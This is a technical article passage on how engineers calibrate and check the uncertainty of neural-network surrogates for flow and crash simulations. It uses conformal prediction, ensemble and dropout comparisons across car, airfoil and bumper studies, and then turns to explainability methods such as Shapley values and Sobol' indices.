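The argument never mentions the network, the physics or the shape of the error distribution.

With $n = 99$ and a target coverage of 95%, $k = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95$, so the engineer sorts the 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest, leaving four larger ones. If that error is 0.006 in drag coefficient and the surrogate predicts 0.291 for a new car, the interval runs from 0.285 to 0.297. If the drag target is 0.300, the engineer can accept the car. If it is 0.295, which is inside the interval, the engineer can't tell from the surrogate whether the car meets the target, and Jia and colleagues would give such a car priority for a solver run. The interval would be the same whether the four largest errors were 0.007 or 0.07.

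A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration cases. With 19, $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.95 \rceil = 19$, and the engineer takes the largest score. With 18, $k = \lceil 19 \times 0.95 \rceil = 19$ as well, but there is no 19th score, so the only interval with the guarantee is infinitely wide. A 90% target requires 9 cases, and a 99% target requires 99. Jia and colleagues' formula uses the largest score when there are too few cases, which is sensible as long as the user knows that the guarantee has dropped to $n/(n+1)$. For Chavare's five held-out bumpers, the guarantee would be 83%.

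### Intervals that widen where the surrogate is weak

In its basic form, the method gives every design the same half-width, so it ignores the information in the spread of an ensemble or the distance in a Gaussian process. Dividing each error by the estimated uncertainty gives a new score, $s_i = |S(x_i) - f(x_i)|/\sigma(x_i)$, and reporting $f(x) \pm \hat q\,\sigma(x)$ then makes the intervals wider where $\sigma$ is larger. If $\hat q$ is 2.4, a bumper with a spread of 3 mm gets ±7.2 mm and one with a spread of 5 mm gets ±12 mm. The guarantee holds even if $\sigma$ is unrelated to the actual error, but the intervals will then be wide in the wrong places.

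Jia and colleagues apply the same idea to their quantile bands. The score is how far the true drag falls outside the band, with separate scores for the lower and upper ends, and a drag inside the band scores zero. Calibration can therefore widen a band but never narrow it. They chose this because the band is meant to help engineers decide when to run the solver. Duan and colleagues add a conformal step after their evidential network, and this step can also narrow intervals that are too wide.

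Held-out runs take a lot of computing time when each one needs thousands of core-hours. Jia and colleagues divide their 400 cars into five groups, train five networks that each leave out one group, and collect the error scores on the cars left out, 400 in all. They then train a final network on all 400 cars and use the pooled scores to estimate its uncertainty. This is a practical compromise, but the scores come from networks slightly different from the final one, so the short proof no longer applies as it stands. They acknowledge that the procedure is not one of the standard constructions.

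### What the guarantee leaves out

The 95% is an average over calibration sets, among other things. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the true coverage from any one calibration set varies by chance, following a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. With 19 calibration cases, there is a 14% chance that the true coverage of a "95%" interval is below 90%. With 99 cases, the chance is 2.5%.

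A manufacturer has only one calibration set, and an authority would presumably want a guarantee for that particular set. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose such a guarantee. It follows from the beta distribution that, to be 95% sure that the coverage is at least 95%, an engineer with 99 cases has to take the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th, and no such guarantee is possible with fewer than 59 cases. The same calculation applies to a clean test set, where 59 passes out of 59 bound the failure rate at 5% with 95% confidence.

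The guarantee also averages over designs. Suppose nine cars in ten are easy, and the intervals contain the true drag for 99% of them. The tenth is hard, and the intervals contain the true drag for only 59% of such cars. The overall coverage is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.59 = 0.95$, so a 95% guarantee holds. But for an engineer who works only on the hard kind, the intervals miss the true drag 41% of the time. A guarantee for each individual design would be better, but *A Gentle Introduction* reports a proof that this is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. Intuitively, with continuous inputs, the calibration set never contains the exact car in question, and without assumptions, the errors on other cars imply nothing about this one.

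A partial remedy is to calibrate each group separately, with one set of scores for estates and another for saloons, or one for each region of an aircraft. Each group then needs at least 19 cases of its own. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues developed their method largely because such groups are often small.

For predicted fields, coverage usually means the share of individual points that fall inside their intervals. If the intervals contain 95% of 10,000 surface pressures, 500 fall outside on a typical car, and they may well be close together, for example around a wheel. The same 95% could also come from 19 cars with every pressure inside the intervals and one with every pressure outside. Jia and colleagues address this by giving each car a single score, the error that 90% of its points stay below, and calibrating over cars instead of points. With their point-by-point method, 15 of the 50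 test cars had fewer than 90% of their pressures inside the intervals, and the car-by-car method reduced that to six. Covering a whole field at once would require using the largest error anywhere on the car as the score, which they rejected because the intervals would become excessively wide.

If the decision depends on drag, it is simpler to calibrate on drag. Each held-out car then gives one score, and the guarantee applies to drag itself.

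### Exchangeability, and how an optimiser destroys it

The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) defines as their joint distribution staying the same under any reordering. In practice, this means that nothing about how the new case was produced sets it apart from the calibration cases. Calibrating on saloon cars and then predicting estates violates this requirement, as does calibrating on many angles of attack for a few wings and then predicting a new wing.

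Sometimes the condition holds by construction. In the fuel tank analysis, the rule prescribes how to draw the random flights, so a manufacturer can draw the calibration flights the same way. The intervals would then be valid for a new flight of that tank, but not for a different tank.

Design optimisation violates the condition however carefully the data are collected. In the earlier example, 1,000 candidate cars all have a true drag coefficient of 0.300, and the surrogate's errors are about 0.003. A conformal 95% interval has a half-width of about 0.006 and contains the true value for about 950 of the cars. But the optimiser returns the car with the lowest prediction, about 0.290, and its interval of 0.284 to 0.296 misses the true value. Choosing the lowest prediction favours designs whose drag the surrogate underestimates, so the chosen car is one of the roughly 50 whose intervals miss.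 This would happen even if all 1,000 candidates came from exactly the same source as the calibration cases.

The problem gets worse when a surrogate guides a design search, because each prediction steers the next step. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. In ordinary covariate shift, new inputs come from a different distribution but are independent of the training data, whereas here the designs depend on the data used to train the surrogate. *Beyond the training set* (2023) shows the effect in a search for proteins with a desired property. The predicted values rose steadily during the search, but their error against the true values grew dramatically, and most of the late designs failed basic requirements for a working protein. Car bodies are very different from proteins, but a search guided by a surrogate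 creates the same feedback loop.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a workable repair for ordinary shifts. The engineer weights each calibration score by how common such cases are in use relative to the calibration set. If estates make up 10% of the calibration cars but 50% of the cars in use, each estate's score counts five times and each saloon's about 0.56 times. This needs a good estimate of both shares and some estates in the calibration set, because no weighting can help with a body style that is missing from it.

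The 2022 paper on biomolecular design extends this weighting to feedback. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) explains that the resulting interval depends on the search method as well as on the surrogate and its training data, so two search methods using the same surrogate can get different intervals for the same design. Intervals also widen as designs move away from the training data, as they should. To use the method, an engineer has to know the probability with which the search would propose each design. A search that samples at random from a stated distribution provides this probability, but the optimisers that engineers use on car shapes rarely do.

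*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) builds conformal prediction intervals into the search to limit the feedback between the surrogate and the designs the search chooses. On synthetic problems and ranking tasks, this raised the intervals' coverage on the designs the search tried, and it found good designs with fewer evaluations when the surrogate was a poor match for the problem. It is an open question whether these results hold for a network with millions of weights trained on a few hundred solver runs.

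Engineers who optimise with surrogates today mostly use conformal intervals more modestly. In *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026), the surrogate predicts injury measures for a pedestrian struck by a car. Contact between body and bonnet can produce errors that do not follow a bell curve, which is a good reason to use the conformal method. Each measure gets a 95% interval, and the designers use these intervals to choose candidates close to a safety threshold for checking with the solver. Candidates whose intervals lie well below the threshold get no priority, which is a weakness because an optimiser tends to produce such candidates when the surrogate is wrong.

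## Do the stated uncertainties hold up?

Two studies from 2026 compared stated uncertainties with solver results not used to train the networks, and their conclusions differ on which method to trust. Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA tested a Gaussian process layer, concrete dropout and an ensemble on cars, airfoils and a crash. Chavare tested dropout and an ensemble on the bumper beam. The software probably doesn't explain the difference, because both studies used NVIDIA's PhysicsNeMo and versions of the GeoTransolver network.

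### The car experiment

The cars come from *DrivAerStar* (2025), a public dataset of 12,000 simulations that vary 20 shape parameters, with a reported average error of 1.04% against wind tunnel measurements. Tangsali and colleagues trained only on 3,252 fastbacks. They used 100 more fastbacks to adjust the error bars, then tested on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estates. Each network predicts the pressure and three components of friction at every point of the surface. The ensemble had five members, and dropout used 20 passes per car.

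Adding an uncertainty method did not make the predictions clearly worse, but they were already fairly rough. The pressure error on new fastbacks was about 21% to 23%, compared with 4% for GeoTransolver on the DrivAerML cars. The average drag error was 4% to 6%.

The multiplier used in rescaling, called the z-RMS, also measures how far off the error bars were. It is the root mean square of the errors after each is divided by its stated standard deviation. If the stated deviations are right, the z-RMS is about 1.

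Suppose a method gives a standard deviation of 2 Pa at four points on a car, and the errors turn out to be 1, 2, 3 and 8 Pa. The ratios are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 4, and the z-RMS is $\sqrt{19.5/4} \approx 2.2$. So the errors are about 2.2 times the stated size, mostly because of one bad point. Coverage counts only whether each error falls inside the band. Three of the four errors fall inside the 95% band of ±3.9 Pa, so coverage is 75%.

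| Method | z-RMS, new fastbacks | Raw coverage of 95% bands | Multiplier needed | Coverage after rescaling: fastbacks | Notchbacks | Estates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process layer | 1.25 | 90% | 1.2 to 1.4 | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Concrete dropout | 4.27 | 51% | 3.6 to 5.0 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Ensemble of five | 3.05 | 68% | 2.6 to 3.4 | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

If the errors followed a bell curve, a z-RMS of 4.27 would mean coverage of only 35%. Dropout's actual coverage was 51%, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the z-RMS.

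The Gaussian process did best before rescaling, but its distance measure contributed only about a tenth of the total standard deviation, or about 1% of the variance. Nearly all of the band came from the allowance for model discrepancy, which the network learns by comparing its predictions with the solver's during training. The dropout and ensemble bands included only disagreement among predictions. Tangsali and colleagues left out the extra variance output that the original ensemble recipe recommends, so the raw comparison favours the Gaussian process.

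### Rescaling

The team used the 100 fastbacks they had set aside to calculate a separate multiplier for each of the four outputs. With these multipliers, all three methods had coverage within half a percentage point of 95% on the new fastbacks. The spread from dropout and from the ensemble was already informative, but on the wrong scale. Without those 100 extra solver runs, an engineer using dropout would have had "95%" bands that missed about half the time.

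Narrower bands are more useful if they are equally reliable, and coverage ignores this. The negative log predictive density scores both properties together:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Lower scores are better. For an error of 2 Pa, a stated deviation of 2 Pa scores 2.11, while 1 Pa scores 2.92 and 4 Pa scores 2.43, so the score penalizes overconfidence more than caution in this example. After rescaling, the Gaussian process had the best score on every body style, even though its coverage fell the most on estates.

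### Does uncertainty grow when the error does?

The growth ratio compares two changes between familiar and unfamiliar cases:

$$\text{growth ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}/\sigma_{\text{familiar}}}{\text{error}_{\text{new}}/\text{error}_{\text{familiar}}}$$

The ensemble's stated uncertainty in pressure was 1.108 times as large on estates as on fastbacks, while its error was 1.346 times as large, giving a growth ratio of $1.108/1.346 = 0.82$. Across all the estimates, this ratio was 0.82 to 0.87 on estates and 0.93 to 0.97 on notchbacks, so uncertainty always grew less than error. NVIDIA's user guide to the software, *Uncertainty Quantification*, notes that rescaling the uncertainty cannot fix this, because a constant multiplier cancels out of the ratio.

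However, the growth ratio can be low even when the error bars are the right size. The ensemble had the lowest ratio on estates but also the best coverage there, 94.7%. This can happen because the ratio appears to use the plain average of the stated deviations but the root mean square of the errors, which reacts more strongly to a few large values. Suppose the error and the stated deviation are both 1 everywhere on a fastback, and on the estate both rise to 10 over the 1% of the surface around the tail. Every error bar is still the right size, but the average stated deviation rises to 1.09 and the root mean square error to 1.41, which gives a growth ratio of 0.77. A low ratio is a reason to look further, and coverage on the new cases is a better test of the error bars.

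An engineer might also want to use the uncertainty to flag unfamiliar cars. To test this, Tangsali and colleagues scored each car by its average stated deviation over the surface. They then calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar car scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If two unfamiliar estates score 3 and 5 and two familiar fastbacks score 2 and 4, the estates score higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

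For notchbacks, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.56, and the margin of error included 0.5 for every method, so the uncertainty could not distinguish them from the training cars. For estates, the AUROC was 0.65 with dropout, 0.72 with the Gaussian process and 0.88 with the ensemble.

Failing to flag the notchbacks did little harm in this case, because the network was about as accurate on them as on the fastbacks. Pressure errors were only about 4% to 5% larger for the notchbacks, and average drag errors were smaller with every method.

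### Airfoils just beyond the trained angles

The second dataset, AirFRANS, contains two-dimensional flows around airfoils. Tangsali and colleagues trained on 645 cases with angles of attack from about −2.5° to 12.5° and tested on 196 cases with angles up to 2.5° beyond either end of that range. They used only the Gaussian process and dropout on this dataset.

Inside the trained range, both methods' uncertainty bands were nearly the right size before any rescaling, with z-RMS values of 1.09 and 1.18. On the car data, dropout had needed a multiplier of about four. An engineer therefore cannot reuse a multiplier fitted to a different network or dataset.

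Outside the range, the rescaled bands were too narrow. The z-RMS was 4.7 for the Gaussian process and 2.0 for dropout. If the errors followed a bell curve, a z-RMS of 4.7 would mean that a "95%" band contains about a third of the true values. The actual share may be higher, as it was for cars, but the band would still be badly wrong.

Dropout's smaller failure is only weak evidence in its favor. Its average error over the four predicted quantities was already 18% inside the range and rose to 19% outside, while the Gaussian process's error rose from 8.5% to 15%. Uncertainty bands appear to transfer well when the network is equally inaccurate inside and outside the range.

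The growth ratio for the Gaussian process was 0.70. If its uncertainty had lagged by that amount at every point, the z-RMS would have been about $1/0.70 \approx 1.4$. It was 4.7, so the errors must have grown most where the stated deviations stayed small. The estates showed the opposite pattern, with a growth ratio that looked worse than the coverage.

The distance part of the Gaussian process still separated unfamiliar cases from familiar ones well, with an AUROC of 0.91. High uncertainty was therefore a useful sign that the angle was unusual, but a poor guide to the size of the error.

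### Why drag uncertainty cannot be summed point by point

Adding up the variances point by point is only right if the errors at different points are unrelated, and even a weak correlation makes a large difference. For $n$ equal contributions, each with standard deviation $\sigma$ and with a correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

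The point-by-point sum leaves out the second square root, which accounts for correlation between points. If 100,000 points are each uncertain by 20% and their errors are independent, the drag uncertainty is 0.06%, which is far too small for surrogates whose drag errors average 4% to 6%. A correlation of only 0.004 between points makes the true figure 20 times larger. So a slight tendency for errors to move together across the car is enough to produce the ensemble's factor of 15 to 22 between the whole-field calculation and the point-by-point one.

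For dropout, the factor was only about 1.1, possibly because the program draws separate random masks for different surface points, so most of the variation is local and cancels in the total. If so, the dropout band for drag would be much too narrow even when each pass gives a whole field. The Gaussian process layer does not produce whole fields, and NVIDIA's guide describes the drag interval computed from the layer's point variances as a lower bound.

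None of the methods gave a drag uncertainty that tracked the drag error consistently enough to rank the methods, partly because of bias. If a surrogate overestimates the drag of every car by 5%, no uncertainty estimate can sort the cars by percentage error, because it is the same for all of them.

Calibrating drag directly is simpler. Jia and colleagues did this with conformal prediction, testing on 50 cars. Before calibration, their 90% intervals contained the drag of 82% to 84% of the cars. Ordinary calibration raised this coverage to 88%, and calibration with scores pooled from five networks raised it to 94%. Pooling also made the coverage depend less on which cars were used for calibration, cutting its standard deviation from 10.4 to 3.1 percentage points. The calibrated intervals averaged about ±0.011, or roughly 4% of a typical drag coefficient in that dataset. That width is realistic,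 but the intervals of two cars whose drag differs by 2% will overlap heavily.

### A crash with no warning

The third NVIDIA test used 150 simulated crashes of a car's body structure, with the thicknesses of 33 front-end parts varied by up to 20%. The team trained on 135 runs, used eight for monitoring and rescaling, and tested on the remaining seven. Of most interest to a crash engineer is the displacement at 185 points around the driver and passenger:

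| | Network without uncertainty | Concrete dropout | Gaussian process layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 31.6 mm | 30.5 mm | 59.5 mm |
| Raw coverage of 95% bands | – | 46% | 83% |
| Coverage after rescaling | – | 98% | 93% |
| Average 95% band after rescaling | – | ±63 mm | ±97 mm |

Before rescaling, the Gaussian process had much better coverage, but its predictions were twice as far off. After rescaling, both coverages look respectable, but a band more than 12 cm wide would still be little help to an engineer who has to keep intrusion within a few centimetres.

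The average also hides the results on the two hardest runs, in which the structure's rebound dominates the motion. The Gaussian process's error was 3.54 times as large on these runs as on the other five, but its stated uncertainty was about the same (0.99 times). For dropout, the error was 1.77 times as large and the uncertainty 0.89 times, or 0.83 after rescaling. Neither method gave wider bands on the crashes that the surrogate predicted worst. Rescaling could not fix this because it applied the same multiplier to every run at each time step.

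All seven designs had thicknesses inside the sampled range, so checking the inputs would not have caught the two bad runs either. As with buckling, a small change in thickness can apparently lead to a very different motion, and a method based on distance from the training data would not flag such a design as unusual.

Seven test runs is a small sample. The team also used the eight rescaling runs to choose which stage of training to keep, which probably made the multipliers a little too small. After rescaling, the z-RMS over the whole structure was still about 1.2 on the test runs.

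### Ten networks that were wrong together

Chavare's bumper study compared a ten-member ensemble with a single dropout network on five simulations that neither had trained on. The comparison used the displacement over time of one point on the front of the beam. Coverage here is the share of the 101 time steps at which the solver's displacement lies within two standard deviations of the prediction, and it should be about 95%.

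| Test run | Ensemble error | Ensemble coverage | Ensemble band width | Dropout error | Dropout coverage | Dropout band width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4% | 5% | 2.4 mm | 3.8% | 100% | 14.5 mm |
| 37 | 2.5% | 6% | 3.7 mm | 3.4% | 100% | 14.3 mm |
| 5 | 3.0% | 67% | 11.1 mm | 4.9% | 100% | 12.6 mm |
| 33 | 3.1% | 67% | 11.1 mm | 5.0% | 100% | 14.1 mm |
| 83 | 3.6% | 65% | 10.0 mm | 5.5% | 100% | 15.3 mm |
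| Mean | 2.9% | 42% | 7.7 mm | 4.5% | 100% | 14.2 mm |

The ensemble error is the average of the ten networks' own errors. The error of their averaged prediction can't be larger and is probably a little smaller.

On runs 16 and 37, the networks agreed to within a few millimetres and were nearly all wrong in the same direction, so the solver's curve lay outside the band about 95% of the time. Coverage was better on the other three runs because one of the ten networks happened to have trained badly, which widened the band. Its test error was 6.69%, while the other nine had errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. If nine networks agree exactly and the tenth differs by a distance $d$, the standard deviation is $0.3d$ and the band is $1.2d$ wide, so one network 9 mm from the others produces an 11 mm band.

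Chavare deliberately kept the bad network, arguing that such failures are part of how an ensemble works and that the ensemble is meant to capture the disagreement they cause. But a failed training run is weak evidence of how hard a particular bumper is to predict. With ten good networks, the bands on all five runs would probably have been as narrow as on runs 16 and 37. Multiplying every band by a constant would not have fixed the ensemble with the bad network in it, because a factor large enough for run 16 would have made the band on run 33 enormous.

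Chavare concludes that dropout is "well-calibrated" and conservative, but only conservative fits the results well. A band of two standard deviations should miss about 5% of the time, or roughly 23 of the 505 time steps, and this one never missed. Taken at face value, that makes the band too wide. But the time steps come from only five independent runs, all at one of the beam's 13,882 mesh points, so a band of the right width could also have contained all five curves by luck. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the dropout band was wide enough for these five beams.

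The dropout network was also much less accurate than the nine good networks, with an error of 4.5% against about 2.5%. A less accurate network needs a wider band, so part of the 14.2 mm covers errors that a better surrogate would not have made. Even so, the band is about ±4% of a peak intrusion of 180 mm, which is good enough for screening.

Chavare also points out that the widest dropout band belongs to the run with the largest error. That is true, but the narrowest band belongs to the run with the middle error. The Spearman rank correlation measures this over all the runs: it is 1 when a larger uncertainty always goes with a larger error, and 0 when the two are unrelated. Ranking the five runs by error and by band width, and writing $d_i$ for the difference between a run's two ranks, gives

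$$1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 16}{5 \times 24} = 0.2$$

With only five runs, that is indistinguishable from no relationship.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, set out the algebra behind the bumper result. Write the error of network $m$ as

$$\varepsilon_m(x) = b(x) + \delta_m(x)$$

where $b$ is the error that the training procedure gives to every network and $\delta_m$ is the part that depends on the random start. Subtracting one network's prediction from another's removes $b$. The spread of the ensemble therefore estimates only the variance of $\delta$, while the mean squared error of the averaged prediction is $b^2 + \sigma_\delta^2/M$ for $M$ networks.

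Suppose $b$ is 4 mm and $\sigma_\delta$ is 1 mm. Ten networks give a typical error of $\sqrt{16 + 0.1} \approx 4.0$ mm but a stated uncertainty of only 1 mm. With a hundred networks, both figures would be about the same. Adding networks only makes the estimate of $\sigma_\delta$ steadier.

Networks that approximate calculations in particle physics have the same problem. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports a bias that an ensemble could not remove and traces it to the network's limited ability to represent the true function.

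Gallant and Wilson measured the effect with ten networks that predict river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada. The error was about twice the spread at low predicted flows and over four times the spread in the highest tenth of predicted flows. On days when the river's flow exceeded everything in the training record, the error was 18 times the spread. These networks predict measured flows, so some of the gap is measurement error, and selecting days by their observed flow may inflate the last figure. The trend is more informative than the levels. For most of the range, the error rose as the spread to the power 1.3, so doubling the spread multiplied the error by about 2.5. A multiplier that corrects the spread on ordinary days is therefore too small for floods.

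The spread was nevertheless good at ranking errors. Discarding the tenth of days with the largest spread cut the root mean square error by 71%, compared with 86% for a perfect ranking. But discarding the days with the highest predicted flow, which needs no ensemble, cut it by 65%. Surrogate studies could use a similar baseline, such as ranking surface points by how steeply the predicted pressure changes around them.

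### Why the two studies rank the methods differently

In the NVIDIA study, the raw ensemble bands on cars were better than the dropout bands, with 68% coverage against 51%. In the bumper study, coverage was 100% for dropout and 42% for the ensemble.

The ensemble fails largely because the bumper problem is simple. Only two inputs vary, both thicknesses, and the 85 training runs cover them densely, so nearly every network gives almost the same answer, including the same mistake. The cars vary in 20 shape parameters, which leaves more room for networks to differ. Chavare makes this point too, and suggests that richer geometry might close part of the gap.

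The difference for dropout is harder to explain by the type of problem, because NVIDIA's crash test also has thicknesses as inputs and displacements as outputs, yet its raw dropout bands covered only 46% to 49%. The settings are a likelier cause. Chavare weighted the penalty that pulls the dropout rates towards 0.5 ten times as heavily as NVIDIA did, at the top of the range that NVIDIA's guide recommends, and started the rates at 0.10 instead of 0.05. Both choices favour more dropout and so wider bands.

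The uncertainty bands also depend on when training stops. NVIDIA's crash team kept the dropout network from epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) because it predicted best, but its dropout rates were still changing, so stopping later would have given different bands. Two engineers with the same data could therefore reasonably get bands of quite different widths.

The two studies also measured different things, millions of surface values on 100 cars in one and a single point on five beams in the other. Neither varied the penalty, the number of training runs or the number of inputs one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. An engineer choosing a method for a new problem can't rely on either ranking and will have to test the methods on solver runs for that problem.

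### What each estimate is good for

The raw spread of an ensemble or of dropout is unsuitable as an interval around a prediction. Ensembles, dropout and the Gaussian process layer can each supply a usable interval after rescaling on held-out runs, as long as new designs resemble those runs. If there are no runs to spare, the Gaussian process layer is the best starting point because its band includes a learned allowance for model discrepancy. It is also the hardest of the three to train, according to NVIDIA's guide. Anyone qualifying a tool that uses dropout should test that it is active during prediction, because the software switches it off outside training, and a program that fails to switch it back on returns zero uncertainty everywhere without an error message.

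Rescaling the stated uncertainties doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect ranking. On cars, the Spearman correlation between stated uncertainty and error across the surface was 0.71 to 0.73 for the Gaussian process and 0.55 to 0.57 for the other two, so an engineer can use any of them to find the doubtful parts of a pressure field. On one airfoil, the correlation for dropout rose from 0.57 with five passes to 0.65 with 20 and 0.66 with 40. In the crash test, the correlation was much weaker, at 0.35 for dropout and 0.21 for the Gaussian process, whose distance part had a correlation of −0.10.

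Ranking whole cars by uncertainty, to decide which ones to run through the solver, worked less well. The test removes the most uncertain cars first and tracks the error of the rest. If four cars have errors of 2, 3, 4 and 9 Pa, removing the one with the largest error lowers the root mean square error from 5.2 to 3.1 Pa, while removing the one with the smallest error raises it to 5.9 Pa. The area between this error curve and the curve for a perfect ranking, known as AUSE, was small for every method, between 0.013 and 0.037 for pressure. Tangsali and colleagues still call the benefit modest. The errors probably differ little between cars of the same body style, so even a perfect ranking would help little.

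The ensemble is meant to detect unfamiliar cars, and the distance part of the Gaussian process is meant to detect unfamiliar airfoils. But in both tests, an engineer could have done better without any uncertainty estimate. The unfamiliar airfoils all had an angle of attack outside the trained range, which a one-line check of the input would catch, and an estate car can be recognized by sight. For shapes that are harder to classify, NVIDIA's *Guardrails* describes a separate tool that compares the geometry with the training set before the network makes a prediction. The rebound crashes would probably have passed this kind of check as well, because only their motion was unusual, not their thicknesses.

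## Does opacity matter, and do explanations help?

An uncertainty band shows roughly how wrong a prediction might be, but not why. Even if the bands on the two rebound crashes had been wide enough, an engineer would not have known what the network got wrong about the motion. With a solver, engineers can usually find out what went wrong, and they rely on being able to do so more than they may notice.

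### What an engineer can't do with an opaque model

Suppose a surrogate predicts that raising a car's boot lid slightly would cut drag by 2%. If a solver had predicted this, the engineer would look for a mechanism in the velocity field, such as air staying attached for longer and leaving a narrower wake. A surrogate that returns only the drag coefficient gives the engineer no field to inspect. One that returns whole fields is better, but its wake can look plausible and still violate conservation of mass and momentum, so it is weaker evidence than a solver's.

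When an engineer traces a solver's mistake to its cause, such as a mistyped material property, they also know which other runs to repeat. After the 45% error on the airliner wing, a developer could add that case to the training data and retrain the network. But this would not show which other wings the network gets wrong for the same reason, and retraining would change all its other predictions too.

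Opacity also makes it harder to judge whether a model will extrapolate. A solver for incompressible flow assumes that the density of the air is constant, which is a good approximation up to about Mach 0.3, so the engineer only has to check the speed. A network has no stated assumption to check. Checking how closely a new car resembles the training cars is a poor substitute, since Transolver failed on cars shaped much like the ones it was trained on.

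Opacity also makes responsibility harder to assign. If a panel fails in service after a conventional analysis, investigators can ask who chose the loads, the material data and the mesh. With a surrogate, the wrong number might come from the solver runs, the choice of training cases, the training or an engineer who used the network outside its range, and the investigators may be unable to tell which. EASA considers that accountability does not change when AI only assists people or works under their full oversight. The engineer who signs the analysis would then presumably be accountable for the number, even though nobody can inspect its origin.

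### Shapley values

Researchers in explainable AI have many methods for recovering some of this understanding from a trained network. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) survey those that suit surrogates in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. For diagnosing individual predictions, they favour methods that split a prediction among the inputs, especially Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing winnings fairly among players.

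Say a surrogate predicts the peak intrusion of a bumper from two inputs, the thickness of the beam and the thickness of the crash boxes behind it:

| Beam | Crash boxes | Predicted peak intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | Thin | 180 mm |
| Thick | Thin | 160 mm |
| Thin | Thick | 170 mm |
| Thick | Thick | 145 mm |

Thickening both parts saves 35 mm, and the engineer wants to know how much of that is due to each part. The difficulty is that the answer depends on the order. Thickening the beam saves 20 mm if the boxes are still thin and 25 mm if they are already thick. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. For $m$ inputs, input $i$ gets

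$$\phi_i = \sum_{U \not\ni i} \frac{|U|!\,(m-|U|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(U \cup \{i\}) - v(U)\big]$$

where $U$ runs over all the groups of inputs that leave out $i$, and $v(U)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $U$ have their new values. With two inputs, both weights are ½:

$$\phi_{\text{beam}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(160-180) + \tfrac{1}{2}(145-170) = -22.5 \text{ mm}$$

$$\phi_{\text{boxes}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(170-180) + \tfrac{1}{2}(145-160) = -12.5 \text{ mm}$$

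The two values add up to −35 mm, as Shapley values always do.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra input. The 20 shape parameters of the DrivAerStar cars give about a million combinations, which would take a surrogate 29 hours at a tenth of a second per prediction and would be infeasible with a solver. Most software therefore evaluates only a sample of the combinations and estimates the values from those.

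### Sensitivity indices

Shapley values explain one design at a time. To find out which inputs matter over a whole range of designs, engineers have long used Sobol' indices, which split the variance of the output. Let $a$ and $b$ be the thicknesses of the beam and the boxes, scaled so that 0 is thin and 1 is thick, and suppose that the surrogate's predictions follow

$$f(a,b) = 180 - 20a - 10b - 5ab$$

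which matches the table at the four corners. If every thickness in the range is equally likely, the variance of $f$ has three parts: 42.2 mm² from the beam alone, 13.0 from the boxes alone and 0.2 from their interaction. Each Sobol' index is one part divided by the total, so the beam accounts for 76% of the variance, the boxes for 24% and the interaction for 0.3%. An engineer short of time could reasonably leave the boxes alone and work on the beam.

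However, the indices depend on the chosen range. If the beam can only vary over the thinner half of its range, the beam and the boxes each account for 50%, even though the surrogate is the same. The indices also don't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. Estimating them takes thousands of evaluations, which a fast surrogate makes practical.

Engineers often plot the average prediction against one input to see the direction of its effect, but this can mislead too. Suppose lowering a car cuts drag when the underbody is smooth and increases drag by the same amount when the underbody is rough. With equal numbers of both, the average curve is flat, and ride height looks irrelevant. Palar and colleagues recommend drawing a separate curve for each car, which would show the two opposite trends.

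### Maps of the geometry

When the input is a whole shape, such as a car body, the usual explanation is a coloured map of its surface. The colour at each point shows the gradient of the predicted drag with respect to that point's position, meaning how much the prediction would change if the point moved slightly. A bright patch around the rear edge of the roof indicates that the predicted drag is sensitive to the shape there.

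Gradients describe only small changes, and they don't add up to the total change. For the thick bumper, they are −25 for the beam and −15 for the boxes, which total −40 mm, while the actual change is −35 mm. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference design to the design being explained. On the path from the thin bumper to the thick one, the averages are −22.5 and −12.5, which add up to −35 mm and equal the Shapley values in this simple case.

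A more serious problem is that a map consists of slopes, and a surrogate with accurate values can still have wrong slopes, as in the hypersonic study. Even a tiny ripple in the predicted drag could reverse the slope in places, and a map drawn there would give the engineer the wrong direction. Flow solvers can often compute the same slopes with the adjoint method, so engineers can check a surrogate's map against the solver's for a few designs.

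### Looking inside the network

Some researchers examine the network's internal features instead of its inputs. Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that opaque internals hinder the use of flow surrogates in safety-critical and regulated settings. They take a frozen, trained surrogate and train a second network on the features it computes at each mesh point. The second network learns to rebuild those features by combining only a few patterns from a large dictionary. This tends to separate mixed features into simpler ones, and Hu and Liu identify patterns that correspond to physical concepts such as vorticity, the local spin of the air.

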